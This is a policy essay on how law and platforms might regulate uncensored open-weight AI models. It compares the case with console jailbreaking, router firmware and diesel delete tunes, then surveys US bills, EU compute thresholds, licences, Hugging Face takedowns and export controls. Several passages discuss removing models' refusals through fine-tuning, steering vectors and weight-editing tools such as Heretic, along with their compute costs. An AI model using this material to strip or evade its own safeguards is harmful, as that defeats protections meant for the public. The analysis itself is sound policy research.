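Filtering training data has better prospects, partly because fewer people have a reason to undo it. More than a thousand accounts have published uncensored models, many of them for fiction, role-play or general conversation. They all have a reason to get past stronger refusals, and anyone planning a crime can use the models they publish. Someone who wants franker fiction has no reason to collect specialist texts on dangerous viruses and train a model on them. A virologist might do so for legitimate research, though, and if that model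 appeared on Hugging Face, other people could copy it.

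## Which laws against device modification changed what people did?

Lawsuits by console and phone makers closed several businesses and volunteer projects, but other people usually kept the tools going. Rules that pushed manufacturers to change their products affected far more owners, including many who had done nothing wrong. Hardly anyone counted users before and after a legal action, so the best evidence of its effect is usually what happened to the tool.

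### Two bans in section 1201

The main American law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 and Sony later used against George Hotz. The text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 121*, bans circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, whether by decrypting the work or by avoiding, removing or impairing the measure. It also bans making, importing, selling or giving away tools for doing so.

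A tool falls under the ban if it meets any one of three tests:

- its maker designed it mainly for circumvention;
- it has little other commercial use;
- its supplier markets it for circumvention.

A second ban on tools covers those that defeat measures such as copy protection, which limit what people can do with a work once they have access to it.

A measure "effectively" controls access under this law if, in normal operation, reaching the work requires applying some information or process with the copyright owner's authority. Passwords and the keys that decrypt console games both qualify, and the lock doesn't have to be hard to break. American courts disagree about whether breaking a lock is illegal when no copyright infringement follows, so a console owner who does it only to run a homebrew program may or may not be breaking the law.

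Anyone who violates either ban can face a civil suit. Someone who does so wilfully and for profit can also get up to five years in prison for a first offence.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from Section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks. Each exemption lasts three years, and petitioners must show that the ban will probably interfere with lawful uses during that time. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that the Librarian cannot exempt people who supply the tools. An owner can therefore be allowed to jailbreak a phone even if the person who provides the program has no permission to do so. Some suppliers could try to rely on Section 1201's permanent but narrow exception for making programs work together.

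### What did the exemptions change?

The Librarian of Congress first allowed phone owners to jailbreak their phones in July 2010, over Apple's objections. Later exemptions added tablets, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers. The Librarian refused to add game consoles in 2012, largely because of piracy. Nobody opposed renewing the jailbreaking exemptions in the 2024 review (Federal Register, 2024). The next renewals would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office plans to recommend keeping every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which faces a full review (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026).

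The 2010 exemption had no clear effect on jailbreaking. People had already been jailbreaking iPhones for three years, and the practice grew until about 2013 and then declined, even though the exemption stayed in force. Some owners may have held back before 2010 for fear of the law, but nobody seems to have measured how many. The timing suggests that new tools, stronger locks and Apple's own features mattered more than legal permission.

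Exemptions probably matter more to businesses, which have lawyers and something to lose. In the 2024 review, Michael Weinberg, who had petitioned for an exemption covering 3D printers, reported that more companies had begun to offer printing materials since the last review. He credited the exemption with assuring these companies and their customers that they wouldn't be breaking the law. This is a petitioner's account, not a measurement, but it is one of the few claims that an exemption changed what people did.

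The exemption system also burdens people whose purpose nobody disputes. In 2021 the Copyright Office supported an exemption that let disabled players use alternative controllers for video games, and recommended that Congress make it permanent. Congress didn't, and nobody petitioned to renew the exemption in 2024. The office concluded that it could not recommend renewal without a petition.

Van der Sar describes another case in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*. Some DVDs and Blu-ray discs came with a digital copy on the streaming service Funimation, which shut down in April 2024. Buyers still have the discs, but they would have to break the encryption to make a replacement copy. Jayden Milne has petitioned the Copyright Office to let them make one copy, of no higher quality than the one they were promised. They would have to destroy that copy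 if they sold the disc. The office has repeatedly declined to recommend broader exemptions for copying discs to newer formats.

### The refusal of an exemption for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters, including a group of academic researchers, wanted it to cover research on other harmful outputs too. They feared that getting around a chatbot's safeguards could count as breaking a digital lock.

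The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) calls AI security research important and probably lawful under copyright, but recommends against the proposed exemption for it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, told the press, "It simply is not within the scope of 1201." The obstacle for these researchers was that AI companies could suspend their accounts, which an exemption from a copyright law would not have prevented.

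The office found that a login does control access, but a banned researcher who opens a new account is using valid credentials and has not broken the login. A limit on the number of requests makes users wait but does not require a credential. The office concluded that the remaining safeguards, which are filters, hidden instructions and alignment training (which teaches a model to refuse), do not control access to a work, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through in the normal course of use. A prompt that tricks a chatbot is processed like any other prompt.

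The researchers had also mentioned fine-tuning, which can remove refusals. The office found that alignment training is "unlikely to be an effective control". One reason was that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by accident, and a safeguard that ordinary use can weaken does not control access well.

If that reasoning is right, removing the refusals from an open-weight model does not violate section 1201, and a program such as Heretic is not an illegal tool under its ban on defeating access controls. The argument is even stronger for an open model than for a hosted one, because someone who has downloaded the weights already has the whole work, and a refusal doesn't restrict their access to it.

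The office left this question open, though, and limited its analysis to hosted services, since nobody had shown that section 1201 hindered research on open models. One paper in the record reported that independent researchers favoured Meta's open models because they could test them at home without losing an account. The office also did not decide whether copyright protects AI models at all, and its view doesn't bind a court. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed that most of the research fell outside the law but thought that some prompts might fall within it. The office did not examine the separate ban on tools that defeat copy protection. A company might argue that a model's refusal to reproduce song lyrics is copy protection.

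The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the refusal because its reasoning was that Section 1201 does not cover common research techniques. The law is therefore a weak basis for action against people who alter open models. It is useful for a forecast mainly because we can see what happened when companies and prosecutors used it against toolmakers.

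### Team Xecuter's chips outlived the company

Team Xecuter sold chips and software that let a Nintendo Switch run pirated games. American prosecutors charged three men in 2020: Gary Bowser, a Canadian, Max Louarn of France and Yuanning Chen of China. Bowser dealt with the public and customers. He pleaded guilty in October 2021 and received a 40-month prison sentence in February 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced*.

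Gary Bowser was sentenced to 40 months in prison over Switch hacks. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $10 million in a civil settlement and $4.5 million in restitution, according to Engadget's *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence for video game crimes*. GamesIndustry.biz's *Gary Bowser sentenced to over three years in prison over Switch hacks* reports that prosecutors put the game industry's losses at more than $65 million. Such estimates depend heavily on how many pirated games people would otherwise have bought.

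The government wanted a five-year sentence for Bowser, partly to warn anyone tempted to continue the group's work, according to TorrentFreak (2022). His lawyers asked for 19 months, arguing that he was not the mastermind and that others had made most of the money. TechSpot reports that neither Louarn nor Chen was in custody when the judge sentenced Bowser.

Other people were already continuing Team Xecuter's work before the sentencing. Copies of its chips were on sale under the name HWFLY in 2021. In 2023 a pseudonymous developer released Picofly, free software that does the same job on a general-purpose chip costing a few dollars. Team Xecuter's software stopped receiving updates, but Switch owners could use Atmosphère, a free custom firmware that volunteers still maintained.

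As with the PS3 dongle, legal action ended one seller's business without removing the tool. Bowser's sentence may still have deterred people who would have built something better or sold it more widely. People who were deterred leave no record, and there is no count of modified Switches from before and after the arrests.

### Yuzu and the later Nintendo cases

Yuzu was an emulator that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a PC. It decrypted the games with keys that users were supposed to copy from their own consoles. Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind Yuzu, on February 26, 2024, arguing that this decryption made the emulator an illegal tool. Nintendo also claimed that people had downloaded pirated copies of one Zelda game more than a million times before the game went on sale.

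Tropic Haze settled within about a week, agreeing to pay $2.4 million and stop distributing Yuzu. Its developers also withdrew Citra, an emulator for an older Nintendo console. Because the two sides agreed on the judgment, no court decided whether an emulator that relies on users' own keys violates section 1201.

Yuzu's source code was public, and copies appeared under new names within days. That spring, Nintendo got GitHub to remove 8,535 copies with a single request. In October 2024, the lead developer of Ryujinx, the other main Switch emulator, ended that project after Nintendo proposed an agreement. Other programmers also continued developing Ryujinx's code.

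The settlement took away Yuzu's download page and also damaged its development, because the people who knew the code best agreed to stop working on it. An emulator needs steady work to run new games, and others who copied the code lacked the original developers' experience with it. An uncensored model needs far less upkeep, because a finished file keeps working. Losing a skilled maintainer would matter more for a program such as Heretic, which has to keep up with new kinds of model.

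Nintendo has also taken small sellers to court. In 2024 it sued Ryan Daly, whose business, Modded Hardware, sold altered Switches, modification chips and the MIG cartridge for playing copied games. Daly agreed in September 2025 to a $2 million judgment and a permanent ban on such sales. His shop closed, but buyers could go to another. The cartridge was still in circulation in June 2025, when Nintendo began to ban Switch 2 consoles that had used it.

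### How European courts looked at locks and memory

European Union law also protects technical locks, but only if they are proportionate, a condition that section 1201 lacks. The EU's Court of Justice set this condition in *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014). PC Box, an Italian retailer, sold devices that let Nintendo consoles run unapproved programs, and argued that its customers wanted to play films and music and run homebrew. The court ruled that the law can protect a lock made of two parts, one in the game and one in the console. But a national judge must consider whether a different lock would have protected the games about as well while interfering less with lawful uses, and what it would have cost.

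The judge also has to consider how people use the devices, especially how often they use them for piracy. This requirement made evidence about users part of the case, but it did not help PC Box. When the case returned to Milan, the court ruled for Nintendo in 2015. A court applying the same approach to uncensored models would look at how people use them, but the existing studies mostly count files and advertised purposes.

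*Sony v Datel* (2024) concerned software that Datel sold for changing how games played on Sony's PSP, a handheld console. In one racing game, the software let players use the "turbo" boost without the usual limit. It ran alongside the game and changed the values of variables the game had stored in the console's working memory, without changing the game's code.

Sony argued that Datel's software unlawfully altered its program. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, because the EU's software directive protects a program's source code and object code, which can be used to reproduce it. The directive doesn't protect the values a program produces while running, unless they also let someone reproduce the program. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then ruled for Datel in July 2025, thirteen years after a Hamburg court had partly ruled for Sony.

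Steering a model is technically similar to the modification in *Datel*, because it changes temporary values in working memory and leaves the stored weights alone. If a court treated a model as a computer program, the developer would have trouble arguing after that ruling that steering infringes its copyright.

The likeness is limited because model weights are learned numbers, not written instructions, and it is unsettled whether the software directive covers them. The ruling is about copyright in a program, so it doesn't affect breach-of-contract claims or laws against what the steered model helps its user do. It is also of little help with an uncensored model that someone saves and publishes, because publishing involves copying the whole file. For many open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, these limits don't matter much in practice, because the licences already allow people to copy and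 alter the models, so there is no copyright claim to bring.

### When routers interfered with weather radar

Copyright law mainly protects the maker of the game or device. Some modifications also affect strangers, and governments have then used other laws.

Routers that use the 5-gigahertz band share part of it with the weather radars that warn airports of dangerous winds. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had traced interference with these radars mostly to small internet providers' outdoor transmitters, some of which were set up wrongly or altered. In 2014 it adopted a rule requiring manufacturers to secure the software of 5-gigahertz devices so that users could not operate the radio outside its approved limits.

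The rule concerned radio settings, but in guidance from March 2015 the FCC also asked manufacturers how they would prevent people from installing third-party firmware, and named DD-WRT as an example. Hobbyists and security researchers protested that custom firmware was often safer than the original because volunteers kept fixing it after the manufacturer had stopped. In November 2015 the FCC replied that it had not meant to ban such firmware, and rewrote the guidance to ask only about the radio.

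For a manufacturer, though, the cheapest way to protect the radio was to lock all of the router's software. In 2016, TP-Link, one of the largest router makers, began to block all custom firmware on models for the American market, citing the FCC's rules. Linksys did the extra work of storing the radio limits separately on its hobbyist line, so owners could still replace the rest of the software.

That August, TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle a different complaint, that some of its routers let users exceed the power limits in the 2.4-gigahertz band by choosing another country in a menu. In the settlement, it also agreed to work with the open-source community and chip makers on letting owners install other firmware, which it had blocked because of the regulator's rules.

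The FCC did not publish a count of altered home routers from before or after its rule, and no one has publicly measured how much interference the rule prevented. But people who bought a locked TP-Link router could no longer choose their firmware, whether they wanted more transmission power or just security updates. OpenWrt and DD-WRT continued on other brands.

The Linksys solution worked because the radio settings could be kept separate from everything else. A model's refusals aren't stored in a separate part of the weights, so a developer can't lock them and leave the rest open. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data is the closest equivalent, since it removes one specific hazard and still lets people change the model in other ways.

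### Diesel trucks and the software that switches off their filters

The best count of illegal modification comes from trucks. A modern diesel pickup has filters and a chemical treatment system that clean its exhaust, and its engine computer cuts power if they fail. Companies sell software, called a delete tune, that makes the computer ignore the missing equipment. Owners buy it to gain power, use less fuel or avoid repairs that can cost thousands of dollars.

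The Clean Air Act bans removing emissions controls from vehicles and selling parts or software to defeat them. In November 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated from its investigations of sellers that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, roughly 15% of the trucks that originally had them. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. The EPA calculated that this was equivalent to adding more than nine million legal diesel pickups to the roads.

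The share of diesel trucks that were altered is far higher than the 5 to 8% of iPhones that were jailbroken at the peak, or the 1.4% of Wiis with the Homebrew Channel, although altering the trucks and selling the tools to do it were illegal the whole time. Owners could save a significant amount of money, local mechanics would often do the work, and many states never inspect diesel trucks' exhaust. The EPA's figure comes from companies it had investigated, so it probably leaves out trucks altered with other companies' products.

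The EPA mostly pursued the companies that made, sold or installed the software. Between 2020 and 2023 it finished 172 civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties, an average of about $320,000 per case, along with 17 criminal cases. Sellers of delete tunes were easier to find than people who give away console tools, because they had shops, employees and payment records. Some stopped selling or closed. The EPA does not appear to have published a later estimate of altered trucks, so it is unknown whether fewer owners now remove the controls or whether the air is any cleaner.

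Two lawsuits tested how far responsibility extends beyond the seller. In 2023 the government sued eBay over more than 343,000 defeat devices sold through its site. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, partly because section 230 shields websites from liability for what their users post. In the second case, EZ Lynk, which makes a device and an app that mechanics use to send software to trucks, argued that it only carried other people's delete tunes. A lower court accepted that defence, but an appeals court revived the case in August 2025 because the government had alleged that EZ Lynk worked closely with the tunes' creators. Making a general-purpose tool therefore did not automatically protect a company from liability if it helped customers misuse the tool.

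Federal enforcement then weakened. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had gone to prison for disabling emission controls on diesel trucks. In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' diagnostic systems, though civil cases remained possible. The EPA had also begun to address one of the owners' complaints, urging manufacturers in August 2025 to change their software so that trucks would no longer lose power suddenly when the exhaust treatment system ran low on fluid or a sensor failed. If that works, some owners will have less reason to buy a delete tune, much as Apple's new features gave people less reason to jailbreak. There are no figures yet on the effects of either change.

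In 2015 the EPA opposed a copyright exemption that would let owners modify the software in their own vehicles, because it expected some to disable emission controls. Two months later it accused Volkswagen of hiding a defeat device in its cars' software. The Librarian of Congress granted the exemption that October. The exemption does not legalise delete tunes, since people who use it must still obey every other law.

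### What each target achieved

| Case | Main target | What happened to the tool | Evidence on use | Effect on legitimate owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone exemption, 2010 | Users, whom it protected | Developers kept releasing new ones | Device counts, but no measure of the law's effect | Less legal risk |
| Team Xecuter | Toolmakers and sellers | Others copied the chips | None | Buyers lost software updates |
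| Yuzu | Toolmaker | Others copied the code, but the team stopped | None | Fewer well-maintained ways to play their games on a PC |
| Modded Hardware | Seller | Other shops still sold similar products | None | Little |
| Router rules | Manufacturers | It survived on other brands | None | Some lost all choice of firmware |
| Diesel software | Mostly sellers and installers | Some sellers stopped; altered trucks remain | One estimate, with no later one to compare | Little direct effect, but costly repairs remained |

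The router rules changed the most for ordinary owners, without a single case against a user. Manufacturers need approval for their radio equipment before selling it in the United States, so they will act on a regulator's hint. They also tend to choose the simplest way to comply, even if that removes something customers were using lawfully.

Cases against sellers worked best when customers needed the seller to keep supplying something, such as updates, hardware or installation, and worst when one copy was enough. Most uncensored models are free files, which makes them more like Picofly than a mechanic's shop. Paid websites that run such models are more like the shop, because they have servers, subscribers and a bank account.

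Ordinary users were rarely defendants in these cases. Suing them one by one would have cost more than it recovered, and Nintendo could penalize them more cheaply by banning their consoles. People who run a model at home have no account for a developer to ban. A government would therefore face the same problem the EPA had with half a million truck owners, with the added difficulty that there is no vehicle to inspect.

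## Who can still be regulated once the weights are public?

A government can't inspect every laptop, but an altered model is usually handled by others before it reaches one. A company trained the original, someone changed it, a website stores the copies, and another company may run them for paying customers. A regulator can identify and fine most of these parties more easily than a person running a model at home. Rules for developers work best before release, and rules for websites work only while people depend on those sites.

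### The American rule for developers is voluntary

A developer has the most control over a model while its weights are still private. The main US federal policy for that stage is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It gave three departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. The developer of a qualifying model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government.

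The order doesn't mention open weights, but it says the framework can't be used as authority to require licenses for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models, which would include publishing weights. Under the order, a developer could let the government test an open model for a month, be told it was dangerous, and publish it anyway. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is illegal whether or not anyone has altered the model.

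There is little public evidence of what the framework has achieved, but government practice may have become stricter than the order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

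Critics object mainly that companies can leave a voluntary framework. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (California Insider, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked for binding government standards with mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). An American framework also has little power over the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models. American and British evaluators tested Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were published, but Moonshot decided when to publish them.

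### What would the bills in Congress do about open weights?

Several bills would replace the voluntary framework with binding rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. The July text of the FRONTIER Act directly addresses model weights. Its sponsors proposed the bill on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of them, Lori Trahan, has since revised it.

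The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. This took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about 1/140 of the bill's threshold. The bill would therefore not cover most of the models people alter and run at home.

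The bill would require a new disclosure when a developer publishes the weights of a model above the threshold. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or copying, and it lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification. A company that had sold access to a frontier model for six months and then decided to publish the weights would have to publish a new report by the release date, including the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk. These provisions would not forbid the release, but a violation could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

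The bill would have less effect after the weights are released. Developers would have to report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, but modification isn't unauthorised if the licence allows it. The security measures the bill requires are for nonpublic weights. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes emergency orders that could restrict a developer's work on a dangerous model, or the model's deployment, for an initial 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. Such an order could make a developer take down its download page, but it couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

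The bill is unclear about whether it covers people who modify someone else's model. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model adds very little compute, but the total could include the original training run, which would put the altered model above the bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶. On that reading, the hobbyist would have to publish a risk report and report serious incidents within 72 hours. But the definition of a frontier developer covers someone who trained a model using the required amount of compute, which suggests the hobbyist is exempt. The bill's heavier duties clearly exclude hobbyists, since they start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

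The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is more explicit. It counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer, and its definition of deployment includes releasing an open-source system. Such a rule could apply to people who alter the largest models, but a government would first have to identify them, and many publish under pseudonyms.

Two newer proposals would give the government more control before release. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The act would also include civil penalties and leave states free to pass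 stronger laws, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which doesn't mention open weights.

Approval before release matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer of a hosted model can still correct a mistake after release. But approval would come late, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, they could match or exceed today's best closed models by then.

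A fifth bill shows how a rule written for hosted models can work badly for open ones. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. No developer can do that to a copy on someone else's computer. If the duty covered such copies, a developer would breach it by publishing the weights of a model in that class, but if it covered only the developer's own servers, it would do nothing about altered copies.

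The Senate has not agreed on its own version. In September, negotiators considered legally requiring developers to design against catastrophic risks and letting the government block releases, according to Reuters reporting cited in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Other lawmakers want more American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote the use of these models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

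### How small is a small change under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act already has a rule for those who modify models. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose AI models have duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess their risks. Open-source providers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their models are in that group.

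Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 explain when someone who changes a model becomes a provider too. The test is whether the change used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, while only running text through the model takes about 2. With some generous assumptions about the amount of text, common changes compare with the threshold like this:

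| Change to an 8-billion-parameter model | Text processed | Operations | Distance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a steering vector from 200 short prompts | 20,000 tokens | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 750 million times |
| Editing the weights, with many test runs | 10 million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 million times |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times |

The changes in the first two rows arguably count as zero, because the test measures training compute and neither change involves training. Someone would have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion tokens of text to reach the threshold.

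The result is similar for a much larger model. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 cost Anthropic about $4,400. At $3 an hour, that would buy about 1,470 hours on a data-centre GPU. A GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could do at most 5.3 × 10²¹ operations in that time. When a modifier can't know how much compute the original model took, the guidelines instead use a fixed figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the most powerful class of model and 3.3 × 10²² for others. The first figure is about 630 times the compute for the removal, and the second is about 6 times.

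The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems and to ban "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until that August, so there is hardly any evidence of how those rules work in practice.

The main objection to the threshold is that compute is a poor measure of what a change does. A company can use a lot of compute to teach a model Finnish without changing its refusals, while an edit that takes little compute can remove nearly all of them. A much lower threshold would impose legal duties on thousands of businesses and researchers who fine-tune models for ordinary purposes. A rule aimed at the removal of safeguards would avoid that problem, but someone would have to test altered models for refusals and distinguish deliberate removal from accidental weakening.

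### Does anyone enforce the licences?

A developer can also set conditions in the licence that comes with the weights, though many licences set almost none. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people alter and republish the model. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 is stricter and forbids people to deliberately remove the model's safety measures. But uncensored copies of Llama 3.2 are available on Hugging Face, openly named as such.

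No developer appears to have sued anyone for removing a model's refusals. Licences have also failed to keep models out of forbidden businesses, since many of the websites that Lin and colleagues studied ignored a ban on commercial use. In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading its leaked first LLaMA model. GitHub took the tool down, but people kept sharing the weights.

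A lawsuit to enforce a model's licence would be hard to win. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, and someone who downloads a copy from a redistributor may never have agreed to the developer's terms. A developer that sues hobbyists may also lose the community that adapts and promotes its models. A licence can still influence businesses whose lawyers read it, but it has little practical force against a pseudonymous publisher.

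### What can Hugging Face take down?

Most casual users get their models from Hugging Face, so it has more practical power over them than any developer does. Its content policy forbids illegal material, malware and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, but it allows uncensored models as such. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and a host that ignores a valid report can lose its protection from liability. An uncensored chatbot is not illegal in itself, so a regulator has little to report under this law.

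Hugging Face can act fast when a file clearly breaks its rules, as it did with the repositories that hid malware. It is less consistent about dangerous models. In October 2026 it removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while similar ones stayed online. If it removed the model because of the marketing, a publisher could avoid removal by toning down the description.

Image tools show a bigger gap between the policy and what is on the site. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the European non-profit AI Forensics. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face removed a woman's clothes from a picture when the testers asked in plain words. Only 3% of the tools that AI Forensics audited had any moderation. These tools were Spaces, small applications that people use in a browser without downloading anything. Hugging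 Face could therefore require filters on them, as a chatbot company does on its own service. That would be a much stronger control than removing a file after thousands of people have copied it.

Removals also tend to shift material elsewhere. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a large site for image models, banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media reported that July that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Copies made by Triangle104, a large redistributor, also outlasted its account.

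Removing a model can still do some good. A person who has to search for it on an obscure site may give up or end up with a fake, and programs that fetch it automatically stop working when its page disappears. But the host's power comes from its convenience, and removing many models could weaken that power. If Hugging Face removed every uncensored model, their publishers would have a reason to build a library elsewhere, as iPhone modders did with Cydia, and nobody would remove malware from it.

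Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives these decisions to the leading maker of AI chips. Governments could find a company of that size easier to pressure, since it depends on export licences and public contracts. But Nvidia also earns money whenever someone buys a GPU to run an open model, so it has little commercial reason to remove models from the library.

### Companies that run altered models for others

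A website that runs an uncensored model can control its use in the same ways as any other hosted service, and a court can order it to do so. Most of the sites that Lin and colleagues found charged their users, so payment companies can also put pressure on them. Civitai's card processor dropped the site in May 2025 over its sexual content.

Some evidence suggests that legal action against such services works. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unreachable from California, though some of them may still serve people elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured whether the sites' users stopped making such pictures or went to other sites.

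Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited nudification apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Banning a purpose avoids the compute problem, because the ban applies however large the model is and however little work went into altering it. It also leaves people free to remove a model's refusals for fiction, security testing or research.

Stan reports the main objection that the tools sit upstream of the apps. The AI Act partly supports this worry because its bans apply to AI "systems", and according to its introductory text, a model becomes a system only when other components are added, such as a user interface. A Space that undresses people in images through a web page would probably qualify, and an open-source licence would not exempt it from the bans. A file of weights on the same website probably would not count as a system. Someone who downloads that file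 and loads it into a general-purpose program has assembled the system at home, where the ban is very hard to enforce.

British law goes further for child abuse images. The UK's crime and policing legislation creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce them, punishable by up to five years in prison. Because possession is enough, the offence applies to an individual who has such a tool on their own computer as well as to a company. Police don't have to show that the tool has already produced an image. But they need a reason to search the computer, so the offence will probably matter most when they already suspect someone of other crimes.

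The offence depends on what the tool was made or adapted for. It clearly covers a model fine-tuned on abuse images, but a general image model without refusals is a harder case, even though it may produce the same pictures. The offence also meant that testing whether a model can produce such images could itself be a crime, so the government created a way to authorise developers and child-protection groups to run these tests.

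Neither approach transfers easily to hacking or biology. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to generate child abuse images, but security testers write attacks as part of their job and virologists study dangerous viruses. A ban on tools designed for cyberattacks would have to distinguish a criminal's model from a tester's by intent or marketing, because both can use the same file.

### Can export controls stop a file?

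American export law covers technology that leaves the country or goes to a foreigner inside it, but it generally doesn't cover information that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

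The government then used export law on a hosted service. On June 12, 2026, ten days after the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, though they later came back. The episode shows that a government can completely stop a model that runs on one company's servers. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would not have affected people who had already downloaded them.

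Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The hardware for running large models is one candidate. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre equipment, so a rule for companies that sell or rent such equipment could affect who runs the model. Such a rule would hardly affect the use of an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop.

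American export controls also don't restrict models from China, where the government has proposed its own rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that a draft of October 16, 2026 would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but leaves out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. This is nearly the opposite of the June directive, which treated access to a hosted model as the export.

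China's draft export rules exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports. China could use that licensing to delay or refuse a particular model's release, which would slow the supply of strong open weights more than any American bill. It could also approve nearly every release, since the commerce ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and Chinese companies gain users abroad by publishing their models. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

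The United States could instead try to keep Chinese models out. In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) describes talk of such restrictions in July 2026 and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's threat of sanctions against foreign companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Cloud companies that offer Chinese models to American customers would have to obey a ban, but people who had already downloaded the models could keep using them, as people do with pirated software.

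### Should governments restrict open weights at all?

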